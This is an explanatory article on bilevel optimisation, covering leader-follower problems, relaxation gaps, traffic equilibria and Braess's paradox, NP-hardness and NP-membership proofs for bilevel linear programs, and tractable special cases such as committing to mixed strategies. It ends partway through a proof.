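# Why bilevel optimisation is hard, and when a convex problem can replace one with an equilibrium inside it

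## Problems that contain another person's optimisation

A bilevel optimisation problem is an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. One party, the leader, decides first. Another, the follower, sees that decision and responds in whatever way suits it best, so the leader has to anticipate the response. In a standard example, a highway agency sets tolls, drivers take the route that is best for them in time and money, and the agency's revenue depends on where they go. *Linear and Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization* (Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt, 2026) gives other examples, including electricity markets, where a regulator writes the auction rules under which firms trade, and drug enforcement, where the police close some smuggling routes and the smugglers send as much as they can along the rest.

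The idea goes back to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied two firms that sell the same good when one can fix its output before the other. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2024) works through the case where the price falls linearly with total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each earns 1/9 in suitable units. If one chooses first and allows for the other's reaction, it earns 1/8 and the other earns 1/16. The form that the field uses today appeared in 1973, in a military application about the cheapest mix of weapons.

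### The general form

Write x for the leader's decision and y for the follower's. Each may be a single number or a long list of them. The leader's problem is to

minimise F(x, y) subject to G(x, y) ≤ 0 and y ∈ S(x),

where S(x) is the set of the follower's best responses to x, that is, all y that minimise the follower's own objective f(x, y) subject to the follower's own constraints g(x, y) ≤ 0. The requirement y ∈ S(x) is the inner condition. To the follower, x is a fixed number. The follower also ignores the leader's constraints G, so if every best response to some x breaks them, the leader cannot use that x. When F, G, f and g are all linear, the problem is a bilevel linear program.

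A very small bilevel linear program already shows most of the difficulties. The follower picks a number y, as large as possible, subject to 0 ≤ y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. For x between 0 and 1 the best response is therefore

y = min(x, 1 − x),

which rises from 0 to a peak of 1/2 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Its graph looks like a tent. The leader picks x between 0 and some upper limit u and wants to minimise −x + 3y: a large x is good, a large y is three times as bad. On the rising slope y equals x, so the leader's cost is 2x. On the falling slope y equals 1 − x and the cost is 3 − 4x.

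When u = 1, the leader chooses x = 1, which leaves the follower only y = 0, and the cost is −1. When u = 0.7, the cost at x = 1 is 3 − 2.8 = 0.2. This is worse than the cost of 0 at x = 0, so the optimal value is 0.

In the tent example, the follower has exactly one best response to each x. In other problems there are often several, and then the leader's cost at x is undefined until we specify how the follower breaks ties. Under the optimistic convention, an indifferent follower picks the response that is best for the leader, and under the pessimistic convention, the one that is worst. The choice of convention can matter a great deal. Suppose the follower in the tent example no longer cared about y, so that every y from 0 to min(x, 1 − x) was a best response. With u = 0.7, an optimistic leader would choose x = 0.7 and expect y = 0, for a cost of −0.7. A pessimistic leader would expect y =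 min(x, 1 − x) at every x, and could not get the cost below 0.

The pessimistic form of a problem can have no solution even when the optimistic form has one. In an example from Salas, the leader minimises |x| + y while the follower minimises −xy over y between 0 and 1. The follower chooses 0 if x is negative and 1 if x is positive, and at x = 0 any y is optimal. The optimistic leader chooses x = 0, assumes y = 0 and gets a value of 0. The pessimistic leader must assume y = 1 at x = 0, which gives a value of 1. A small negative x gives a value of |x|, so the pessimistic leader can get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it. According to *Bilevel Programming Problems* (2025), game theorists more often use the pessimistic form, while optimisers have preferred the optimistic one because it is simpler to handle.

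### Convexity and duality

A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. The follower's problem in the tent is a linear program for any fixed x. Linear programs are a special case of convex problems, which minimise a convex function over a convex set. A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph.

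Convex problems are tractable because every local optimum is also a global one. If a better point existed elsewhere in the feasible set, the segment towards it would lie inside the set and the objective would improve from the first step, so the starting point could not have been a local optimum. An algorithm can therefore move downhill from any feasible point without getting stuck at a merely local optimum. Linear programs, and most convex problems that arise in practice, can be solved in time polynomial in their size.

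The tent fails this test, although every function in it is linear. The pairs (x, y) that satisfy the inner condition form only the outline of the tent, not the area beneath it. Both (0, 0) and (1, 0) lie on the outline, but their midpoint (1/2, 0) does not, because the follower chooses 1/2 at x = 1/2. This creates a local optimum at x = 0.7 when u = 0.7. If the leader starts there and reduces x, the cost keeps rising from 0.2 until it reaches 1 at the peak, and the true optimum lies on the other side.

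The feasible set can also be disconnected. With u = 1, if the leader also requires y ≤ 1/4, the upper part of the tent is removed and the feasible set splits into two pieces, x from 0 to 1/4 and x from 3/4 to 1. If the same constraint is in the follower's problem instead, the tent gets a flat top and stays in one piece. Beck and colleagues credit Candler and Norton with noticing, in 1977, that even linear bilevel problems can have non-convex and disconnected feasible sets. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) notes that the general bilevel problem is non-convex even if every function in both levels is convex.

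Bilevel optimisation also relies on duality. Take the follower's two upper limits, y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x, and average them with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Any such average is a valid upper limit on y, and the dual problem is to find the weights that make this limit as low as possible. These weights are the multipliers. At x = 0.3 the best weights are 1 on y ≤ x and 0 on the other limit, which proves that y cannot exceed 0.3, the value the follower attains. If a linear program has an optimum, its dual has the same optimal value, so the duality gap, the difference between the two values, is zero. A multiplier also measures how much the follower gains when a limit is relaxed slightly. Here, relaxing y ≤ x by 0.01 raises the follower's optimal value by 0.01, while relaxing the other limit changes nothing.

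### What NP-hard means

Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions. An optimisation problem becomes one when we ask whether some feasible choice has an objective value of at most a given number. The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with input length. The class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes" that quickly, however long the proof takes to find. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), by Lance Fortnow on the weblog Computational Complexity, gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

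A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all of them. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Whether P equals NP was still open in late November 2026, when Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), put the probability that they differ at 96 per cent.

Bilevel linear programs are NP-hard, even though the leader's problem without the inner condition and the follower's problem for any fixed x are both ordinary linear programs. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (Buchheim, 2026) proves that the yes-or-no version is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete. These results describe the worst case, and many individual bilevel problems are easy. The tent, for example, can be solved by hand in a minute.

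### Relaxations, restrictions and the gap

One way to handle a hard problem is to solve an easier one that resembles it. A relaxation keeps the objective and enlarges the feasible set. In a minimisation, its optimal value is at most the true one, because every point that was feasible before is still feasible. A restriction shrinks the feasible set, so its optimal value is at least the true one. Solving both therefore gives a lower and an upper bound on the true optimal value.

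The most obvious relaxation of a bilevel problem drops the inner optimality condition and keeps all the constraints, including the follower's, so the leader picks y as well as x. The literature usually calls this the high-point relaxation, though Beck and colleagues point out that the name fits only some examples; "leader-controls-all relaxation" is more descriptive. In the tent example, the leader may now use any point on or below the tent up to x = u. That region is convex and the problem is a linear program, with solution x = u, y = 0 and objective value −u.

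The relaxation gap is the difference between the optimal values of the bilevel problem and its relaxation. In the tent, it depends on u.

| Upper limit u | Bilevel value | Relaxation value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

At u = 1 the relaxation picks the point (1, 0), and the follower would also choose y = 0 there. Tsai and Avraamidou, in *Assessing Triviality in Random Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization Problems to Improve Problem Generators* (2025), call a bilevel problem trivial when the relaxation's solution is feasible for it, and they found that naive generators of random test problems often produce such cases. At u = 0.7 the relaxation picks (0.7, 0), but the follower would choose y = 0.3. Only a bound on x changes between rows of the table, while both players' objectives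 stay the same, yet the relaxation's gap rises to 3/4 and then falls to zero. The follower's duality gap is zero for every x and u, so the two gaps measure different things.

Guessing which of the follower's constraints binds gives a restriction of the problem. If the leader commits to the rising slope, where y = x and x is at most 1/2, the problem becomes a linear program with value 0. Committing to the falling slope gives another linear program, with value 0.2 when u = 0.7. Since the tent consists of these two slopes, the smaller value is the true answer. This method works well for one tent, but if the leader's constraints link the tents of thirty followers, there are 2³⁰ combinations of slopes, more than a billion.

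An exact reformulation has the same optimal value as the original problem, and its solutions also yield a solution of the original. A problem from Beck and colleagues shows that the first condition does not guarantee the second, even when the leader and the follower have the same aim. Both want to make y as large as possible. The leader chooses x between 0 and 2 and must keep y ≤ 3/2, while the follower faces y ≤ 1 + x and y ≤ 3 − x. The relaxation and the bilevel problem both have the optimal value 3/2, so the gap is zero. But every x from 1/2 to 3/2 is optimal in the relaxation, and only the two end points solve the bilevel problem. At x = 1, for example, the follower would choose y = 2 and break the leader's limit.

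### When the follower is a crowd

Often many people respond to the leader, and they get in one another's way. The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, and Roughgarden's *Routing Games* (2007) treats it in detail. One unit of traffic travels from a suburb to a railway station and can split between two roads. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it. Here x stands for the drivers' choice, as is usual in traffic problems, and no longer for a leader's decision.

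As long as x is below 1, anybody on the wide road would save time by switching. So everyone ends up on the narrow road and takes an hour, for a total travel time of 1. This is a Wardrop equilibrium, a state in which every used route is a quickest one. It is the traffic version of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing alone, except that each driver is too small to affect the travel times.

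The total travel time is (1 − x) · 1 + x · x = 1 − x + x², which is smallest at x = 1/2. If someone could direct the drivers to achieve this, half would take an hour and half thirty minutes, for a total of 3/4. This is the social optimum, the outcome with the lowest total cost. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the cost of the social optimum, here 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

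Roughgarden proves that 4/3 is also the worst possible ratio for road networks of any size in which each travel time has the form ax + b, with a and b non-negative. The ratio can be higher when travel times rise more steeply with traffic. If the narrow road takes x² hours, the ratio is about 1.63, which *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives as the worst case for quadratic travel times. The ratio grows without bound as the power of x increases.

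In Wardrop's model, where each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, all equilibria have the same total cost. With a few large players, the total costs can differ. Roughgarden describes a network with four players and two equilibria, one costing 4 and the other 10. The price of anarchy uses the worse equilibrium, which costs 10. A planner facing such a game needs a convention for choosing among equilibria, just as a leader needs one for choosing among the follower's tied optimal responses.

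Traffic equilibria are linked to bilevel problems because, as Beckmann and co-workers observed in the 1950s, the Wardrop equilibria are exactly the solutions of a certain convex optimisation problem. *Phase Transitions of the Price-of-Anarchy Function in Multi-Commodity Routing Games* (2023) builds on this result. For Pigou's roads the function to minimise is (1 − x) + x²/2, where x²/2 is the narrow road's travel time added up over the traffic from 0 to x. The function's slope is x − 1, which is negative until x = 1, so the minimum is at x = 1, the equilibrium. The drivers' separate choices lead to this minimum even though no driver is trying to minimise the function.

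So the crowd can take the follower's place. A planner, meaning a leader who seeks the common good, chooses instruments such as tolls, prizes or road capacities. The resulting traffic equilibrium is the solution of an optimisation problem whose data depend on those instruments and whose objective differs from the planner's. The inner condition is that the traffic is in equilibrium, and dropping it lets the planner route every car. For Pigou's roads with no instruments, the value is 1 with the inner condition and 3/4 in the relaxation, a gap of 1/4. In *An Exact Solution Algorithm for the Bi-Level Optimization Problem of Electric Vehicles Charging Station Placement* (2025), the planner decides where to put charging stations within a budget while drivers settle into an equilibrium, and the relaxation without the equilibrium requirement gives a lower bound on the cost.

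Braess's paradox shows how much the inner condition matters to a planner. One unit of traffic can take either of two routes. Each route has a stretch that takes x hours when x units of traffic use it and a stretch that always takes one hour, and the two routes have these stretches in opposite orders. The traffic splits evenly and everyone needs 3/2 hours. Suppose the planner can add a free, instantaneous link between the midpoints of the routes, which lets drivers use both congestible stretches and avoid the fixed ones. Every driver does so, and everyone needs 2 hours. In the relaxation, where the planner also routes the cars, the journey takes 3/2 hours with or without the link, because the planner can leave the link empty. The bilevel problem of whether to build also has the value 3/2, so the relaxation gap is zero. But the relaxation ranks building and not building as equally good, and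 a planner who builds on that basis adds half an hour to everyone's journey.

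## Why bilevel linear programs are NP-hard

Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time when their variables can take any value in a range, but they are NP-hard when each variable must be either 0 or 1. Many classical hard problems have this 0-1 form because they consist of yes-or-no choices, such as whether to pack an item or whether to make a statement true. Bilevel linear programs are hard because the leader can use the follower's response to impose the 0-1 restriction, even though all the functions are linear and all the variables are continuous.

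### Forcing a variable to be 0 or 1

A 0-1 linear program minimises c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, where each of x₁, …, xₙ is 0 or 1. Any such program can be written as a bilevel linear program as follows.

1. The leader chooses x subject to Ax ≤ b and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, so fractions are allowed for now.
2. For each xᵢ the follower has a variable yᵢ ≥ 0 with the limits yᵢ ≤ xᵢ and yᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ, and maximises the sum of the yᵢ. No limit involves two different yᵢ, so the follower makes each one as large as it can be, which gives the tent response yᵢ = min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ).
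3. The leader adds the constraints yᵢ = 0. A tent has height zero only at its two feet, so the only x that survive have every xᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

The leader still minimises c·x over the same points that were feasible in the 0-1 program. The translation only adds n variables and 2n constraints, so a fast algorithm for bilevel linear programs would also solve 0-1 programs quickly. Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization*, credit this short version to Audet, Hansen and co-workers in 1997. The follower always has a single best response, so the problem is equally hard under the optimistic and pessimistic conventions.

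### Three weights and a target

The subset-sum problem shows the reduction at work on a small scale. Given some whole-number weights and a target T, the question is whether some of the weights add up to exactly T. This is NP-complete. Let the weights be 3, 5 and 6. The leader picks x₁, x₂ and x₃ between 0 and 1 with

3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ = T

and minimises y₁ + y₂ + y₃, while the follower maximises the same sum under the tent limits. The leader no longer needs the constraints yᵢ = 0, because the value of the problem is 0 exactly when some 0-1 choice hits the target.

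For T = 8 the leader takes the weights 3 and 5, so x = (1, 1, 0) and the value is 0. For T = 10 no subset sums to T, since the only possible totals are 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. The leader's best choice is x = (0, 1, 5/6), which uses all of the weight 5 and five sixths of the weight 6. The follower then sets y₃ = 1/6, so the value is 1/6.

The leader-controls-all relaxation has value 0 in both cases, because a leader who also controls the follower's variables can set every yᵢ to 0 for any x. Any fractional x that meets the target is then optimal. The relaxation gap is 0 for T = 8 and 1/6 for T = 10, and the relaxation's value is the same whether or not a suitable subset exists.

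### Exactly opposed objectives

In the subset-sum problem, the leader minimises the quantity that the follower maximises. The leader's choice also changes what the follower is allowed to do, which is enough to make the problem hard. By contrast, a zero-sum game in which two players choose at the same time from fixed lists of strategies is an ordinary linear program.

The leader's cost is concave because it is a sum of tents, meaning that a line segment between two points on its graph never goes above the graph. The cost is also concave in every linear min-max problem where x affects only the follower's limits. By duality, the follower's best value is the smallest of many weighted combinations of those limits. Each combination is a linear function of x, and the smallest of several linear functions is concave. A concave function on a bounded polyhedron has a minimum at a corner. For T = 10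 the leader's feasible set has four corners, each with one fractional coordinate, and their costs are 1/6, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/3. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of weights n.

The difficulty disappears if the leader's aim is reversed, so that both leader and follower want y₁ + y₂ + y₃ to be large. The relaxation in which the leader controls all the variables is then exact, and a single linear program finds the optimal value, 1, at x = (1/2, 1/2, 1).

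Duality can also remove the follower from the problem. The tent yᵢ is the smallest value of wᵢxᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)(1 − xᵢ) over weights wᵢ between 0 and 1. The leader can therefore choose x and w together and minimise the sum of these expressions, with no inner condition. But the objective contains the products wᵢxᵢ and is not convex. This is a disjoint bilinear program, meaning that it has products between two separately constrained groups of variables. Conversely, according to *A symmetrical linear maxmin approach to disjoint bilinear programming*, every disjoint bilinear program can be rewritten as a linear max-min problem.

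Hansen, Jaumard and Savard proved in 1992 that bilevel linear programs are hard even in this min-max case. The optimistic and pessimistic conventions are equivalent in this case because all of the follower's best responses give the leader the same objective value.

### Large numbers and strong hardness

Subset-sum is hard only when the numbers are large. An algorithm can go through the weights one at a time and keep a list of the possible totals. With 3, 5 and 6, the list grows from 0 alone to 0 and 3, then to 0, 3, 5 and 8, and then to all eight totals. Totals above T can be dropped, so the list never has more than T + 1 entries, and the work for n weights is roughly n times T steps. That is fast if T is a few thousand, but a T with a hundred digits takes only a hundred characters to write, and the list could then have more entries than any computer can store. The running time is polynomial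 in the size of the numbers but exponential in the length of the input. Complexity theorists call such a problem weakly NP-hard. Salas warns that the hardness proof from this family of problems assumes that the numbers are written in binary.

A problem is strongly NP-hard if it stays NP-hard when all numbers in the input are at most polynomial in the input's length. Keeping a list of totals does not help with such a problem. The tent reduction gives strong hardness if we start from a logical formula instead of weights. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 1. The leader satisfies one such inequality for each clause and again minimises the sum of the tents. The value is 0 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, and every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1. Hansen, Jaumard and Savard started from KERNEL, the problem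 of deciding whether a directed graph has a set of nodes with no arrows between them and with an arrow from the set to every node outside it.

For bilevel linear programs, the difference between weak and strong hardness is small, because one can use continuous variables to build large numbers from small ones. For example, 5x equals x + v, where v = 2u and u = 2x. A weight with a hundred digits needs a little over 330 doublings. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2025) uses a chain of halvings in the same way to remove exponentially large constants from its proof. Using doublings in the subset-sum reduction leaves no coefficient above 2, so that reduction also proves strong hardness.

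### The early proofs

Robert Jeroslow gave the first proof in 1985, as a by-product of a more general result about linear programs in which several players move one after another. He showed that each extra player takes the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP is the first level, and the second contains problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in a single step. Two players reach the first level, so bilevel linear programs are NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (2026) recounts that Jeroslow also showed that a bilevel program with only 0-1 variables is complete for the second level. The levels differ because a linear program has a short proof of optimality, a solution of its dual, while no such proof is known for 0-1 programs in general.

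Ben-Ayed and Blair (1988), in *Computational Difficulties of Bilevel Linear Programming*, described Jeroslow's theorem as little known and gave a simpler proof, which appeared in a journal in 1990. They started from a version of the knapsack problem, which asks for the largest total that can be made from a given set of weights without exceeding a limit. With weights 3, 5 and 6 and a limit of 10, the best total is 9. In their reduction, the leader maximises the total weight minus a penalty, M times the sum of the tents. If M is too small, taking a fraction of a weight can score higher than the best choice of whole weights. With M = 1, the point (0, 1, 5/6) has a total weight of 10 and a penalty of 1/6, so it scores about 9.83 instead of 9.

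Ben-Ayed and Blair proved that any M above the square of the largest weight a is enough, so 37 works here. Their argument turns any fractional x into a 0-1 point that is better for the leader:

- A fraction of at most 1 − 1/a goes down to 0. The leader loses some weight, but the saving in penalty is larger.
- If two fractions are above 1 − 1/a, the leader raises one and lowers the other, with the total weight unchanged, until one of them is 1. The penalty does not increase.
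- If a single fraction above 1 − 1/a remains, it goes up to 1. This adds less than 1 to the total weight, and since all the numbers are whole, the total cannot pass the limit.

The same paper contains small examples on which two published algorithms fail. One of them, the grid search that Jonathan Bard proposed in 1983, relied on the claim that the bilevel solution also maximises some weighted average of the two players' objectives, which would make it the solution of an ordinary linear program. In the counterexample the leader maximises x + y and the follower minimises y, subject to 4x + 3y ≥ 19, x + 2y ≤ 11 and 3x + y ≤ 13. The follower picks y = (19 − 4x)/3, so the leader's objective becomes (19 − x)/3. The leader's best choice is x = 1, which gives y = 5 and a total of 6. But the point (3, 4) is better for both players, with a total of 7 and a smaller y. Every weighted average therefore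 ranks (3, 4) above (1, 5), so the search can never find (1, 5). The players can't reach (3, 4) either, because at x = 3 the follower would choose y = 7/3. The grid search ends at (4, 1), with a total of 5.

The other algorithm was the parametric complementary pivot method of Bialas, Karwan and Shaw, then the usual benchmark for new methods. On an example with one leader variable and two follower variables, it stopped after wrongly ruling out a value of 2 for the leader, who could reach 2.5. Ben-Ayed and Blair concluded that both algorithms were only heuristics, and that exact methods would probably need some form of branching, as in integer programming. *Some properties of the bilevel programming problem* (Bard, 1991) later gave another proof of NP-hardness and two examples of bilevel problems that have no solution.

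### A short proof of "yes"

To be NP-complete, the problem must also belong to NP. This means that whenever the leader can achieve a cost of at most a given number α, there is a short certificate that lets us verify this quickly. The pair (x, y) is the natural candidate, because we can solve the follower's linear program for that x and check whether y is optimal. But it is not obvious that there is always a suitable pair whose numbers are short enough. According to Buchheim, nobody had published a rigorous proof of membership in NP before his own, which uses a basis of the follower's program as the certificate.

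In the tent example, adding slack variables s and t turns the follower's limits into the equations y + s = x and y + t = 1 − x, where y, s and t are all non-negative. With two equations and three unknowns, we can set one unknown to 0 and solve for the other two, which are called the basis.

- With s = 0 we get y = x and t = 1 − 2x. This is valid for x up to 1/2 and is the rising slope.
- With t = 0 we get y = 1 − x and s = 2x − 1. This is valid for x from 1/2 upwards and is the falling slope.
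- With y = 0 we get s = x and t = 1 − x. This is valid for every x between 0 and 1, but the basis fails the test for optimality, because the follower gains by raising y.

The test for optimality uses only the follower's objective and the coefficients of the follower's variables. The leader's x appears only on the right-hand side of the equations, so it affects whether a basis is valid but not whether it passes the test. A basis that passes is valid when x satisfies certain linear inequalities, and for those x the follower's optimal value is a linear function of x.

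Buchheim's certificate is therefore a list of the variables in the basis. The checker confirms that the basis passes the test, then looks for a pair (x, y) that meets both players' constraints, makes the basis valid, achieves the follower's optimal value and gives the leader an objective value of at most α. These conditions are all linear, so the search is a single linear program. For the weights 3, 5 and 6 with T = 8, the certificate is "falling, falling, rising", and solving the linear program gives x = (1, 1, 0).

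The checker only requires y to be as good for the follower as the solution that belongs to the basis, so y need not be that solution. In an example of Buchheim's, the follower is indifferent among all y from 0 to 2 and the leader requires y = 1, but the only basic solutions are y = 0 and y = 2. Under the pessimistic convention, the certificate needs one more basis to prove that even the worst tied response gives the leader an objective value of at most α, and two more for each of the leader's constraints to prove that no tied response violates it.

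Two other proofs have followed. Sugishita and Carvalho show that if an optimal pair (x, y) exists, then one exists with short rational numbers, so the pair can serve as a certificate after all. *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (2026) translates the bilevel problem into a robust linear program, in which a solution must satisfy the constraints for every case in a given set of uncertain data.

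### A union of polyhedra

Each basis that passes the test gives a polyhedron of feasible pairs (x, y), and the feasible set of the bilevel program is the union of these polyhedra. Sugishita and Carvalho describe the same union in terms of which of the follower's constraints bind. An optimistic bilevel linear program therefore has an optimal solution whenever it is feasible and its value is bounded.

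With three tents there are 2³ = 8 combinations of slopes. For T = 10, three of them contain no feasible point, since they cannot reach a total of 10. The other five give these linear programs:

| Slopes for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Best x in this piece | Leader's cost | Local minimum of the whole problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| rising, falling, falling | (0, 1, 5/6) | 1/6 | yes |
| falling, rising, falling | (1, 1/5, 1) | 1/5 | yes |
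| falling, falling, rising | (1, 1, 1/3) | 1/3 | yes |
| falling, falling, falling | (1, 4/5, 1/2) | 7/10 | no |
| rising, rising, falling | (1/2, 1/2, 1) | 1 | no |

Every row is easy to compute. As Buchheim points out, the hardness comes only from having to choose the right basis. Naming one combination of slopes proves that a subset with total 8 exists, but proving that no subset has total 10 requires ruling out all eight combinations, or finding an argument that covers many of them at once. With n tents there are 2ⁿ combinations.

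### Local optima are hard too

A leader who cannot find the best decision might settle for a local optimum, which no small change improves. At (1, 1, 1/3) in the table, every small step raises the leader's cost, yet that cost is already twice the optimal one. Local optimality is quick to check with three variables, but Vicente, Savard and Júdice (1994) proved in *Descent Approaches for Quadratic Bilevel Programming* that checking whether a given point is a local optimum of a bilevel linear program is NP-hard in general.

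The construction starts from a point where every xᵢ is 1/2. An extra variable x₀ opens a box around this point, in which each xᵢ can range from 1/2 − x₀ to 1/2 + x₀. The follower's tents now reach 0 at the ends of these ranges, so the leader's objective is 0 only at the corners of the box. Each corner stands for an assignment of true and false to the statements in a formula, and further linear constraints cut off the corners that violate the formula. The objective is also 0 at the starting point. That point is therefore a strict local minimum, with a lower objective than every other point nearby, exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. The box can be arbitrarily small, so even a tiny neighbourhood of the point contains the entire 0-1 problem. A change to the objective extends the result to local minima that need not be strict.

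Prokopyev and Ralphs (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Finding Locally Optimal Solutions in Bilevel Linear Optimization* that finding some local optimum is no easier than checking a given one. They build a bilevel linear program from a graph and a number k. If the graph has no set of more than k nodes without links between them, the only local optimum is the origin. Otherwise every local optimum is far away, on the outer boundary of the leader's feasible set. An algorithm that got even roughly close to any local optimum would therefore determine whether the graph has such a set, which is NP-hard.

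### What hardness means for a given instance

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that a particular instance is difficult, or that difficult instances are common in practice. Hansen, Jaumard and Savard, who proved the strong form of the hardness result, also wrote one of the more successful early algorithms. In *New Branch and Bound Rules for Linear Bilevel Programming* (1989), they reported solving problems with up to 250 leader variables, 150 follower variables and 150 constraints. Kleinert and colleagues cite a more recent experiment on 1,077 instances, some with several thousand variables and constraints, in which the methods tested solved 1,051 within an hour. However, these instances came from collections of test problems, and success on them does not guarantee success on a new application.

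In the worst case, it is also hard to approximate the optimal value of a bilevel linear program or to confirm that a proposed solution is optimal. Sugishita and Carvalho turn a logical formula into a bilevel linear program, with a leader who maximises, whose optimal value is 1 if the formula can be satisfied and 0 if it cannot. An algorithm that always came within 0.4 of the optimal value could tell the two cases apart, so approximating the value this closely is NP-hard. They also prove that confirming optimality is coNP-complete, which means that deciding whether a proposed solution is *not* optimal is NP-complete.

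NP-hardness also limits when a convex problem can replace a bilevel one. If a polynomial-time procedure could turn every bilevel linear program into an equivalent linear program, we could solve them all in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. This argument doesn't rule out such a procedure for bilevel problems with additional structure.

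## Which restrictions make the problem easier

A bilevel linear program is hard to solve when the follower has too many bases to search one by one. If a restriction keeps the number of bases small, we can solve one linear program for each basis and keep the best answer. Other restrictions, such as allowing the leader only one variable, look just as severe but leave exponentially many bases.

### Few follower variables or few follower constraints

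If the follower has n non-negative variables and m further constraints, the dual problem has m multipliers and n + m inequalities. At each corner of the dual's feasible region, some m of the inequalities hold with equality, so the number of corners is at most the number of ways to choose m items out of n + m. This bound is 5,151 with 2 variables and 100 constraints, or with 100 variables and 2 constraints, and about 10²⁹ with 50 of each. If either n or m is fixed at k, the bound grows roughly like the k-th power of the other.

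Ketkov and Prokopyev (2025), in *A Note on the Complexity of Bilevel Linear Programs in Fixed Dimensions*, base an algorithm on this count. The multipliers at each corner give a limit on the follower's objective that is linear in x, and the corners do not depend on x. For each corner, we solve a linear program over x and y with both players' constraints and the requirement that the follower's objective reach that corner's limit. Any y that reaches it is a best response, because no response can exceed the limit. In the tent example, the limits are x and 1 − x, which give the two linear programs for the rising and falling slopes.

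Liu and Spencer proved in 1995 that bilevel linear programs can be solved in polynomial time when the number of follower variables is fixed, and Deng analysed the same case in 1998. Buchheim's arguments give the same result when the number of follower constraints is fixed. In practice the fixed number has to be very small, because even ten follower variables and a thousand constraints allow more than 10²³ corners.

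### Committing to a mixed strategy

Game theory has a case with a much shorter list. The leader commits in public to a mixed strategy, which is a lottery over its actions. The follower knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, and picks the action with the best expected payoff. In this example the leader chooses the row, and its payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
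| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which is better for it in both columns. The follower then plays Left, and the leader gets 2. A leader who can commit to Down gets 3, because the follower answers with Right. The leader can get more than 3 by committing to a lottery between Up and Down. If it plays Up with probability p, the follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right.

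- The follower accepts Right if p ≤ 1/2. The leader then gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is largest at p = 1/2, with a value of 3.5.
- The follower accepts Left if p ≥ 1/2. The leader then gets 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, which is largest at p = 1, with a value of 2.

The best commitment is therefore half Up and half Down, for a payoff of 3.5. Conitzer and Sandholm introduced this method in 2006. It solves one linear program per follower action. It is fast because the follower's probabilities only have to be non-negative and add up to 1, so its feasible set has one corner per action. The leader's lottery changes the follower's objective but does not move these corners. Security agencies have used such computations to randomise checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and to assign air marshals to flights.

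At p = 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and the payoff of 3.5 assumes that it picks Right. A pessimistic leader would get only 1.5 there. With p = 0.49 it gets 3.49, so it can get as close to 3.5 as it likes without reaching it. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018) report in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* that, with one follower, both the optimistic and pessimistic versions have polynomial algorithms based on linear programming. When several followers play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, even finding the equilibrium that is best for the leader is NP-hard.

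*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) merges the separate programs into one. The leader chooses a probability for each cell of the table, draws a cell, and recommends its column to the follower. Linear constraints ensure that the follower does not gain by ignoring the recommendation. Here, Up-Left must be at least as likely as Down-Left, and Down-Right at least as likely as Up-Right. If a solution uses both columns, we can move all the probability to the column with the higher average payoff for the leader, keeping the proportions between its rows. This breaks no constraint and does not lower the leader's payoff, so one column is always enough and the optimal value is again 3.5. The merged program is an exact reformulation of a bilevel problem as a single linear program. In tests on games with 50 actions per player, it was usually faster than the separate programs,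 although preliminary experiments suggested that it scales less well to larger games.

### One leader variable

Sugishita and Carvalho prove that bilevel linear programs remain NP-complete even with one leader variable, no leader constraints, and every variable between 0 and 1. The follower's response can change exponentially many times as the leader's variable moves across its range, so tracking the response is not an efficient method in general.

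In the proof, the leader's number θ encodes a whole truth assignment in its base-3 digits, with 0 for false and 2 for true. The follower reads the digits one at a time.

1. It starts with u₁ = θ and computes w₁, which is 0 if u₁ is at most 1/3 and 1 if u₁ is at least 2/3. In between, w₁ rises in a straight line.
2. It sets u₂ = 3u₁ − 2w₁. This removes the first digit and moves the others one place to the left.
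3. It repeats both steps with u₂, and so on for n digits.

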